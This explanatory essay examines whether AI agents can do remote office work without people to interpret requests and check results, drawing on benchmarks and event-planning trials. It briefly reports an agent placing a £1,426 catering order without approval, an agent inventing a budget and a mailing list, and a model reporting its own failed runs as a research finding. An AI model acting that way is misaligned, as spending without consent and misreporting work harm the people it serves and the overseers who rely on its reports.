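# Will AI systems need people to translate and check work that involves the human world?

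## The question and the terms it needs

Office workers spend much of their time finding out what other people want, arranging it with third parties by message and telephone, and checking that it was done correctly. Technology companies now offer AI agents for the same work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software, messages or calls, without instructions at each step. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a personal agent called Dots in late September 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026). According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, the company says it can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. By December it could also book restaurant tables and order groceries for subscribers to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan, as iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent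 to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reported. People disagree about whether such systems will eventually do all of this work unaided or will still need someone to explain the human world to them and check their work.

Suppose that a man types one sentence to an agent: "Arrange the lunch after my father's funeral, forty people, near the church."

This is a keyboard-and-phone task, meaning a person could do it from a distance with a computer and a telephone. A planner in another city could find the church on a map, list the restaurants within walking distance, call them, agree on a menu, pay the deposit and write to the guests. But the sentence leaves out most of what will decide whether the family thinks it was a good lunch, such as whether a burial follows the service and when the guests will then arrive, whether the widow can manage stairs, and whether this family expects a hot meal with wine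 or sandwiches and tea. Two of the uncles may not have spoken for ten years. Much of this is local knowledge, which means facts about particular people and places that nobody has written down where an agent could read them. A mistake, such as a restaurant seating the forty mourners next to a birthday party, shows only on the day.

The lunch is therefore also a human-world task, meaning one whose success depends on what particular people want, understand, accept or do. "Keyboard-and-phone" describes how the work is done, while "human-world" describes what makes the result right. The disagreement is about the large body of work that fits both labels.

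Delegation means giving a task to a person or an agent who decides how to do it. A man who looks for restaurants on a map is using a tool, but when he writes "arrange it", he delegates the lunch and no longer chooses the restaurant himself. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI systems, makes the same distinction and treats each delegation as a decision with consequences for quality, accountability and risk. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that authority and responsibility pass along with the work, so somebody becomes accountable for the outcome.

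The same paper, from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics by which delegated tasks differ. Four matter most for the funeral lunch. Verifiability is how much time, effort and money it takes to establish that the outcome is right. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. Contextuality is how much history and circumstance the work requires, and subjectivity is how far success depends on preference. A mathematical proof is easy to verify because a program can check it line by line. The funeral lunch is hard to verify and hard to undo, and it depends heavily on context and preference.

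### The stages of a delegated task

The request comes first, and it is nearly always too short. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an explanation from aviation and medicine, where senior people leave details out of their instructions because they wrongly assume that juniors already know them. Similarly, the grieving son has been to family funerals all his life, so it does not occur to him to mention the stairs.

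Next, someone has to interpret the sentence, turning it into a task with a date, a budget, a guest list and a list of things to avoid. This is the first half of translation, which here means turning what a person wants into a task that an agent can carry out, and later turning the result into something people can use. The agent may fill the gaps by guessing or asking, or a person who knows both the family and the software may fill them. Tomašev and colleagues worry about guessing, because current agents tend to comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. They call for agents that recognise when an acceptable request is too ambiguous to act on and ask the person who made it to clarify.

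Asking people what they want does not always settle the matter, because what they want can change. A reporter for the Brazilian magazine Exame spent a week with Dots and had it build a calendar of economic events. In *Uma semana com os dots* (2026), the reporter concedes that many of the revisions were not the agent's fault, because the requests grew after the first version arrived. Similarly, a son may discover that his father hated fish only when he sees a sample menu.

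Then the agent has to deal with others, and its actions begin to bind people. Tomašev and colleagues use email to mark the boundary, because a message that has reached an outside recipient can't be recalled the way a draft can be discarded. Two attempts to have agents organise events went wrong at about this point. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes the first, from June 2025, in which four agents set out to gather 100 people for a story reading in San Francisco. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, searched for a venue with a budget that did not exist. It later invented a mailing list of 93 people, which all four agents spent four days trying to recover. None of them could phone a library about a room, so a member of the public offered to call. The organisers eventually told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park, and 23 people came.

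In the second, more recent attempt, seven agents were organising a technology networking event in Britain under the supervision of three people. A reporter corresponded with one of them for Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent*. Another had placed a catering order for £1,426 without approval. The student who ran the project said that the agents did not distinguish between public and private conversations. That distinction matters at a funeral, because whatever the son tells the agent about the two uncles must not reach them.

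The agent's result for the lunch is a set of documents that includes a booking confirmation, a menu and a message to forty guests. The second half of translation is putting this result into words the guests can use. A line in the confirmation such as "function suite, level 1, access via rear" has to be rewritten to tell an aunt which door to use and that there is a lift.

The last step is verification, which means finding out whether the result is what the person wanted, and not only whether it looks right. The confirmation may show forty places, the correct date and an address 300 metres from the church, so anyone who compares it with the original sentence will pass it. But if the burial ends an hour after the kitchen closes, the booking is wrong, and only someone who knows about the burial can see that. The feedback delay is the time until it becomes clear whether a piece of work was right.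 Here it may be three weeks, and by then nobody can repair anything. Unverified delegation means acting on the agent's work without anyone having checked it. Exame's reporter found that even in a calendar, dates, times and events had to be checked before anyone at the magazine used them.

People can enter at any of these stages, so the phrase "human in the loop" has come to mean several things. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* distinguishes a person who prompts and steers the system, one who takes over at key moments such as payment, and one who reviews the finished work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on how AI is likely to spread through the economy, uses the phrase more strictly, only for systems in which a human reviews and approves every decision or action. It predicts that this review will either become rubber-stamping or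 lose out to less careful competitors. A middle sense is more useful for delegated office work. In this sense, a human in the loop is a person who must supply information, approve a step or check a result before the work counts as done. The son is in the loop when he answers a question about stairs and again when he approves the deposit. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a similar approval step, in which American users of Dots approve purchases before the agent completes them.

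### Two positions

On one view, agents will do the whole task. A remote worker uses only a keyboard, a screen and a telephone, so an AI system with the same tools and enough skill can do whatever the remote worker does, including ringing the restaurant and the son. If the agent needs to know more about the family, it can ask, as a hired planner would. Bohnsack's *In the Loop. On the Loop. Out of the Loop* quotes a blunt version of this view from a widely shared post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who expects that in the medium term "nothing that can be done on a computer is safe."

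On the other view, people are still needed both before and after the AI does its work. AI models capture shared human experience imperfectly, so somebody must turn the son's sentence into a workable task, and somebody must check whether the lunch on offer is the one he wants. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay forecasts a similar division of labour, in which a growing share of human work consists of specifying tasks and overseeing the systems that perform them. Arvind Narayanan, one of its two authors, predicts in a set of slides that most future tasks will be of this kind. The essay's reasons are somewhat different, though: mainly the harm errors can do and the wish to keep control, and only partly that much organisational knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having put it into words.

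### Three senses of "need"

Someone who says that AI will need humans may be making any of three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The boldest claim is that the system cannot do the work alone. A fair test would compare it with a human planner who had never met the family, because any planner needs a client who wants the lunch and can answer questions about the budget and the stairs. If the system asks the same questions as the human planner and gets the same answers, the son is simply its customer. The claim is meaningful only if the system needs more from people than a competent stranger would, for instance an intermediary who rewrites the request or notices which question the system failed to ask.

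One could test the claim by giving agents and professional planners the same one-line requests, a telephone and the right to ask questions, then having the families judge the lunches. The claim would gain support if the agents' lunches were consistently worse for reasons of family and custom, but equally good lunches would count heavily against it. The San Francisco reading is weak evidence by this standard. The agents had no voice because of their equipment in 2025. The invented budget is more telling, but it points to unreliability rather than ignorance of how people live.

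A more modest claim is that checking the work is still worthwhile even if the system can do it. This depends on how the harm from mistakes compares with the time and effort of checking, so the answer can differ between a funeral and a sales lunch even when the same agent arranges both. *HAIF* proposes that teams record error rates, review time and false acceptance rates (how often a reviewer passes faulty work), which are roughly the figures needed to test the claim. The claim holds if reviewers keep finding serious faults, and the harm those faults would have done outweighs the effort of reviewing.

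The case for human checking can fail in several ways. Errors may become too rare to justify reviewers' time, or reviewers may approve faulty work. Reviewers may also make good work worse. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that in chess, a human paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. If a second AI system checks as well as a person does, checking is still useful but no longer requires people. Tomašev and colleagues add that for high-consequence tasks, proper monitoring may cost so much that it is cheaper to give the whole job to a human. The £1,426 catering order is evidence about checking more than about ability, because the agent was able to place an order but did so without anyone's consent.

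The remaining claim is that law or preference requires a person even though the system can do the work. A statute may require a human signature, a restaurant may refuse bookings from machines, and an aunt may be hurt to learn of the arrangements from a machine. Enforced rules that require a human would support this claim, as would customers who pay more for the human service even though they know the two are equally good. The claim weakens if those customers switch as soon as the price gap widens, or if legislators drop the signature requirement.

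Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, who teach marketing at King's College London, doubt that preference will protect many jobs. In *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, published in Scientific American, they suggest that friends and relatives with AI-powered apps could give patients the "human touch" for free. Similarly, the aunt may insist on hearing about the lunch from a person, but a niece can call her, so the family doesn't need to pay a planner to do it.

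### For now and for good

Each of the three claims has a temporary and a permanent version, and writers on the subject often switch between them. Axios ends its survey by suggesting that the industry's promise of humans in the loop may prove to be a placeholder. Tuncdogan and Acar deliberately distinguish the two versions. They expect AI to replace every job eventually, and they expect the last to go to be telling AI what people want and when they want it. On their account, the need for translation is real but temporary. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay covers a period of decades and does not say what follows the world it describes.

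Tests of current systems can settle only the temporary version, and their results soon go out of date. Four agents could not find a room in San Francisco in mid-2025, but some eighteen months later a consumer product was booking restaurant tables. The permanent version needs a reason that better models would not remove. Unwritten facts are a weak candidate if the agent can ask for them. Wishes that people form only when they see a draft are a better candidate, but they show that the client must stay involved and don't show that an intermediary is needed. Without such a reason, the evidence has to come from trends across generations of models. If each generation did better on tasks whose facts are all in writing, but the shortfall on tasks like the funeral lunch stayed the same even when models could ask questions, that would suggest a lasting need for people. A temporary need would be more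 likely if both shortfalls shrank together.

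## The case that any keyboard-and-phone task can be automated

The view that agents will do every keyboard-and-phone task unaided starts from how few tools a remote worker needs. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A remote worker receives only text, sound and images, and sends back only words and clicks.
2. People do whole jobs this way, so the work needs no other channel.
3. An AI system can receive and send the same things, so the channel is no barrier to it.
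4. What still separates the system from the worker is skill and context, and a system can learn both.

If all four steps hold, an AI system can eventually do any keyboard-and-phone task. The steps don't show when this will happen or whether customers or the law will accept the result.

### Who makes the argument

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known list of interfaces in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It describes a future "powerful AI" with everything available to a person working virtually: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and the internet. Through these it could order materials or give people instructions. Amodei offers the list as part of a definition and does not defend each item. He also names things that limit what intelligence alone can do, such as the pace of the outside world and gaps in the available data.

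Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closer to arguing that context can be learned. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicts a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He concedes that the chatbots of 2024 lacked context and compares them to a clever recruit five minutes into the job. He expects agents to gain that context much as recruits do, by reading the company's documents and message history.

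Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who sit at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers, within 12 to 18 months, which means by some point between February and August 2027. The interface argument cannot support this forecast, because it shows at most that there is no physical barrier to automating these tasks. The forecast also assumes that AI systems have nearly finished learning to do them, and only tests of actual systems can show whether that is true.

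### What the remote worker knew before she logged on

In 2020, roughly a third of American workers moved to remote work at short notice, a large test of whether people can do whole jobs through a screen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that US output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected, and that much of the fall may have come from people leaving the workforce. It takes this as a sign that remote work can replace much in-person work.

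But the people who started working from home in 2020 had often spent years in the same offices, and they knew which colleague says "fine" when something is wrong. Every remote worker brings knowledge to the job that she gained away from the keyboard and phone. The funeral planner knows from going to funerals that people who have stood at a graveside in February want something hot, and that a waiter should not ask the widow who is paying.

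The argument's weak point is its first step, which describes what passes through the keyboard and phone during the job but leaves out what the worker already knew. The planner's success shows that these tools are enough for someone with a lifetime of human experience, but it doesn't yet show that they are enough for an AI system that has its training instead.

A defender of the argument can answer that much of that life is on record. Novels, advice columns and online forums describe more funerals than any planner could attend, and AI companies train their models on such text. Remote workers also serve people whose lives are unlike their own. A call-centre employee in Manila can sort out a hotel booking in Ohio without having been there. And an AI agent can ask the son about his family, as the planner does.

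Asking works well for the stairs once somebody has thought of them, but the planner learned which questions to ask from earlier funerals. The employee in Manila has never seen Ohio, but she has ordinary human experience, such as standing in queues and being overcharged. The point about written records is the strongest of these answers because it turns the dispute into something researchers can measure, namely how much of ordinary human experience a model has picked up from descriptions of it. If the model has picked up too little, the fault lies in what the system has learned, not in its interface, and better training might correct it.

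Aschenbrenner's remedy also works better for a company than for a family, because a company keeps minutes, contracts and years of messages. The people who were at the table may be the only record of the quarrel between the two uncles, although a family's group chat probably contains more than the family realises.

### How much work is at stake

Epoch AI estimated how much work a person could do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. It used O*NET, a US government-sponsored database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each task as remote or not. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of the tasks as remote. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman made the best-known earlier estimate in 2020, looking at whole jobs instead of tasks. They found that 37% of US jobs, which pay about 46% of US wages, could be done entirely from home.

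The two figures look similar but do not agree. In Epoch AI's data, the five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three are in 18%. Epoch AI suggests that the results differ because the studies had different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue in a pandemic, when patients put up with seeing a doctor by video, while Epoch AI wanted to know which tasks an agent with a computer might take over.

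The 34% figure is rough because a model assigned the labels from short written descriptions, and the study's author checked only a small random sample by hand. It also combines very different kinds of work, since reconciling two spreadsheets and calming an angry customer can both be done from home. If the interface argument is right, it covers about a third of tasks but rather few whole jobs. That would still matter a great deal. In Epoch AI's most conservative scenario, in which AI multiplies the number of remote workers at least a hundredfold and half of the displaced people find other work, the US economy doubles in size.

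### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests the argument most directly, by giving AI agents real remote projects to complete. The researchers are mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Their 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, music, data analysis and web applications. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The professionals reported spending 28.9 hours per project on average, although half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200.

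In one brief reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a client wants a new version of their engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. The agent receives a photograph and a table of specifications. It must return a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where they rate the agent's version at least as good as the professional's. People still do this grading because when the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it gave two of the newest models pass rates two to three times too high.

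When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or about six of the 240 projects. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with about 4%. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on only the 218 projects evaluators had scored before the US government restricted access to Fable 5.

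Then the best score more than doubled in four months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's announcement of its November model, gives a rate of 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, reports the same figure from the benchmark's official ranking of 10 November. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, so only one model has made this gain so far.

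According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety announced that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. That rate fits the past year, since the score doubled about four times in about thirteen months, from 2.5% to 41.3%. But it can't continue for long, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) also warns against projecting the trend forward, even though he is an industry analyst who expects severe disruption.

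Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the first agents had one hour per project and suspect that this made the models look worse than they were. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second AI agent also criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

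Still, better models probably account for most of the increase. Opus 4.5 scored below 4% even after the researchers lengthened the time limit and installed more software. In July, Fable 5 completed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5 under broadly similar conditions, apart from the budget.

The official leaderboard page for Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no margin of error for the automation rate. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, chance alone would make the 41.3% rate uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the lead over Opus 5.5. The page also reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but that figure dates from when nearly all the work was bad, and two people who reject almost everything will almost always agree. A model that passes two projects in five presumably produces many more close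 calls.

### Why longer projects are not harder for AI

Researchers often measure an AI system's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can finish. This assumes that longer tasks are harder, which holds reasonably well for programming. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they took professionals, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased.

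Human hours measure how long work takes a person, which can have little to do with how difficult it is for an AI system. A 3D model of a set of earbuds with five short animations took a professional 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30. Brand and Burnham think that such multimedia work has many fiddly details that people need time to get right. An AI system can produce in minutes a digital painting or a program that would take a person hours. Yet in July AI systems still could not reliably transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving video game by playing it, both of which a skilled person does quickly. An agent's success therefore depends on which abilities a project requires, and even a short project may require one that the agent lacks.

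The same is probably true of the funeral lunch. A planner might spend a day on it, mostly on calls, menus and messages. She needs only a few seconds to realise that the burial will make everybody an hour late. An agent's ability to handle month-long projects doesn't show that it would notice the delay.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

The Remote Labor Index leans heavily towards visual and audio work. Two other benchmarks, both with tasks written by experts, are closer to ordinary office work. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment or answering a citizen's question about a government savings plan. Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The February figures in this table come from Brand and Burnham's review.

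| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts, made hard for AI |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what is needed | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed |
| Grading | People compare AI and human work | People compare AI and human work | An AI judge checks a list of facts |
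| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
| Best score, November 2026 | 41.3% | – | – |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored the 74% on GDPval. Experts preferred its work to the professional's in 60% of cases and called a tie in another 14%. Newer models are certainly better, but their scores come from a different kind of comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version called GDPval-AA, and in September it gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 its highest rating so far, 1,853 points. This is an Elo rating, a scale from chess that ranks competitors by how often they beat each other. Fable 5.1 scored 130 points more than Fable 5, which on the usual scale means judges would prefer its work about two times in three. The rating compares models only with other models, so it can't be converted into the share of tasks they do as well as a person.

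Opus 4.6 scored the 30% on APEX-Agents, and current models would probably score much higher. On Mercor's separate benchmark for software work, Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June, 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

In February, the best systems matched or beat professionals on about three quarters of one set of tasks but 4% of another, so no single percentage describes how much remote work AI can do. The longer working times explain part of the gap, as Brand and Burnham note, but another part arises because AI models are weaker at pictures and sound than at text.

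### A complete brief and no conversation

Brand and Burnham object that in all three benchmarks, the agent receives one fixed set of instructions and hands in one result. Real work often involves a long exchange in which people find out what the client wants, settle the requirements and react to drafts. The tasks also aren't tied to any company's policies, habits or strategy. APEX-Agents adds some disorder, with duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients, but its instructions are still complete.

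One of its tasks asks which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training programme. A manager would answer partly from knowing these people, such as who panics at new software and who is about to retire but hasn't told anyone. The test puts everything the agent needs in the files, which turns a question about people into a search through documents.

The Remote Labor Index goes further in this direction. Mazeika and colleagues left out any project that required dealing with people, such as tutoring or customer service, and any that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. These choices make sense for a test that others must be able to repeat, but they remove two of the main features of the funeral lunch, the calls to other people and the wait to find out whether it went well.

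The researchers also made sure the brief was complete. The freelancer who had done the job supplied the brief and the files, and the researchers went back and asked when something was unclear. By then the freelancer knew what the client had wanted, because the client had already accepted the work. People had therefore done the first half of the translation, turning what the client wanted into a complete brief, before the agent started.

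The grading removes another difficulty, because evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the ring without asking the woman who will wear it. Competent work will satisfy a reasonable client, but the son needs a lunch that satisfies his mother. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how evaluators put themselves in a paying customer's place, or whether they sometimes judge by surface qualities.

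The rise to 41.3% is still strong evidence for the interface argument. An agent working only through a computer now completes, to a professional standard, a large share of projects that took people days. The 2.5% figure from October 2025 no longer supports the claim that remote work is beyond AI. The result also bears a little on whether agents understand people. One project calls for an animated advertisement that builds trust in a tree-care company, and an agent can hardly do that well without some sense of what viewers find trustworthy.

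The evidence is much thinner for human-world tasks in general. Scale AI sorted the early agents' failed projects by type of failure, and a project could fail in more than one way. It found that 45.6% had poor, sometimes childlike, workmanship and 35.7% were incomplete. Others had corrupt files, or a house whose design changed from one view to the next. These are mostly failures of craft, so a model that avoids them will score much higher even if it has learned nothing about what a particular client meant but did not write down.

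Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, where the agent has to gather more of the context itself. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. They would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, though the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a graph too crowded to read easily. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a setting so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

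Better models have not yet changed this result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the one that leads the Remote Labor Index, and none met the employee standard.

These results come from a single small employer and should be interpreted cautiously. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch AI has since partly automated that step. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will always show AI failing at the rest. Human employees also often produce first drafts that need revision, and such a draft may still save a colleague hours.

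Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores on the three benchmarks would change office jobs without eliminating them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as many programmers already do. This is close to the view that people will translate and verify, at least for a while. But they base this forecast on programming, and none of the three benchmarks measures whether an agent could also do the planning.

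A small change to the Remote Labor Index would make it a fairer test of the funeral lunch. The researchers could give the agent the client's first message, sent before the freelancer had asked any questions, and let the agent reply.

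## Translating between a person's request and the task

A client's first message is never complete, and making it longer helps only up to a point. Psychologists and economists have explained why, and their explanations account for different gaps in the son's request for a funeral lunch.

### Common ground

*Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, gives the standard account. People in conversation rely on common ground, which is what they both know and know that they share. The son can write "the church" because he assumes that the reader knows which one. His sister would know, and he could leave out nearly everything else when writing to her, because she also knows about their mother's knees and the two uncles. An agent may have found the right church on a parish website, but the son can't rely on this shared knowledge until he knows that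 the agent has it.

Clark and Brennan also describe how people add to their common ground. One person says something, and the other gives a sign of having understood it, such as a nod or a fitting reply. They move on once both believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose. Ordering a coffee takes little evidence of understanding, but people repeat a card number back digit by digit. If the reply reveals a misunderstanding, they can correct it in a few seconds, before it leads to a mistake. For example, the sister asks, "The place with the steps?" and the son says that their mother would never get up there.

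On this account, it makes sense to start with a short request. People try to keep down the total effort for both sides, and saying a little and waiting for questions is usually less work than foreseeing every possible misreading. This works only if the listener asks. An agent that replies "Of course, I'll take care of it" seems to have understood, but it could write the same words with the wrong church in mind.

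### Incomplete contracts

Economists have found the same problem in contracts. No contract covers everything that might happen, because the parties can't foresee it all, writing terms down takes time and money, and a court could not verify some of the terms.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because breaking it does not reduce the reward. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though his contract doesn't mention it, because he knows that employers object to breakages and that other people would hold him responsible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that human contracts work because shared norms and institutions fill the gaps, and that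 AI systems will need some way of drawing on the same norms.

The son's request leaves out both norms and common ground. The norms are customs any competent caterer knows, such as not seating mourners beside a birthday party. An agent might know them too, depending on how well it has learned such customs. The common ground includes facts specific to this family, such as that the two uncles have not spoken for ten years. An agent would have to learn this from the family, even if it understood funerals perfectly.

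### The funeral lunch, gap by gap

The son's sentence gives a lunch, the occasion, the number of guests and a rough location. He assumes far more, including that the reader knows the date, that forty is a firm number, that he may spend the family's money and that his mother wants a restaurant at all. An agent can fill each gap by inferring the answer from custom, looking it up or asking.

| What the sentence leaves out | How an agent could find out |
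|---|---|
| The room should be quiet and separate from other parties | Infer it from custom |
| Nobody should present the bill to the widow | Infer it from custom |
| Which church, and when the service starts | Look it up in the death notice or the son's calendar |
| When the kitchen closes, and whether there is a lift | Look it up, or call the restaurant |
| Whether a burial follows, and how many guests will go | Look for the undertaker's emails, otherwise ask |
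| Whether forty includes the children | Ask |
| How much the family wants to spend | Ask, since past restaurant bills are a poor guide |
| Whether the widow can manage stairs | Ask |
| Whether any guests should sit apart | Ask |
| Whether the son wants to choose the menu or be spared the choice | Ask |

The son could immediately answer any question in the lower half of the table if somebody asked. Few people would bring up a family quarrel with a stranger unprompted, but most would mention it if a planner asked whether anyone should sit apart.

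An agent has to notice when a request is missing something, ask a question that elicits it, and adjust its plan to the answer. Researchers have tested all of these abilities, but mostly on programming and database work, where a computer can check the result.

### Whether agents notice and ask

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could already do. Trained annotators added three to five flaws to each task's instructions by removing facts, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. One database request asks about "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another asks for figures on schools in northern California and then names schools in the south.

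The agent can question a simulated colleague, a language model with a list of the missing facts. The colleague reveals a fact only if the agent asks about it specifically, and answers any other question with "irrelevant question".

Many of the gaps become apparent only once the work has begun. On the database tasks, questions from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 covered 11% of the gaps when it could see only the written request, and 63% when it could also explore the database and the company's notes. Similarly, a funeral planner may think of the burial only when the restaurant mentions that its kitchen closes at three.

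With complete instructions, the four models in the study solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 64% to 88% of the programming tasks in at least one of three tries. When the instructions had gaps that the models had to discover themselves, the best scores were 38% on the database tasks and 12% on the programming tasks.

The scoring is strict because an agent must clear up every gap to solve a task. An agent that catches each gap 62% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did on the database tasks in the main test, would catch all four gaps in a typical task only about 15% of the time, and would do so at least once in three tries about 38% of the time. That happens to match Opus 4.6's measured score, although the same calculation predicts far too low a score for GPT-5.4-Pro. An agent can therefore catch most of the gaps and still score low. The scoring also treats all gaps alike, whereas the family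 would probably forgive a planner who forgot to ask about the children but not one who forgot the burial.

The models were worst at detecting gaps in programming tasks, where none found even 40% of them. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned general programming practice so well that they fall back on it and miss that a particular project needs something else. An agent that has read about thousands of funerals might similarly treat a particular funeral like the rest.

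Claude Opus 4.7 led the leaderboard for Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in mid-2026, solving 27.7% of all tasks, plus or minus about five points. Opus 4.6 solved 24.3% and GPT-5.4 solved 9.3%. These models are all older than the ones that now lead the Remote Labor Index. The leaderboard doesn't include human engineers, so it doesn't indicate whether a competent stranger would have caught more.

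### How much better instructions help

Part of the problem is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of tasks in commercial coding products. Most of these products have a built-in tool for asking the user a question, but the agents seldom used it, and some products discourage questions once the work has started.

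The researchers then added instructions on when and how to ask, and warned the agent that it would fail if it didn't. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%, while Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, went only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded best to a plain instruction to ask. Claude Code had been using the existing code as a reason not to ask, and it improved more when the researchers forbade it to infer answers from that code. Both still did much worse than agents with complete instructions.

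Training helps too. After Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for well-aimed questions, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. What it learned on one kind of work carried over to the other. This is evidence that AI systems can learn when to ask, and it suggests that their makers had mostly trained them to finish tasks alone.

### Which gaps agents miss

Agents use questions well when a request has few gaps. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could otherwise do. On tasks that require several software tools, removing two pieces cut Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 100% to 39%. The rate recovered to 81% when the model could question a simulated user. That is far better than the HiL-Bench results, probably because there were fewer gaps to find and some of them mattered less.

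Pu and colleagues also found that vague details can be more dangerous than missing ones. Agents that read "the file" or "an appropriate color" often guessed wrong with confidence, but when the detail was left out entirely, they sometimes noticed that something was missing. The son's "near the church" is similarly vague. An agent can easily settle on 800 metres without considering whether the older guests can walk that far.

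A larger test from October 2026, *AM-Bench* by Huang, Li and colleagues, fits the earlier finding only after an adjustment for unanswered questions. It ran five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions with missing or ambiguous information. Missing information lowered the success rate more than ambiguous information did. But nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to wait for an answer failed the task. Huang and colleagues then estimated what the results would have been if every agent that asked had received the full instructions. On that estimate, a missing goal did less harm than an ambiguous one.

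Their results on unstated restrictions are more worrying. When the goal was unclear, the agents' task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, but a client would at least notice that the work was unfinished. When a restriction was unclear or missing, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that respected the restriction fell by 73 percentage points. According to the same estimate, asking questions would have prevented few of these violations, presumably because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists.

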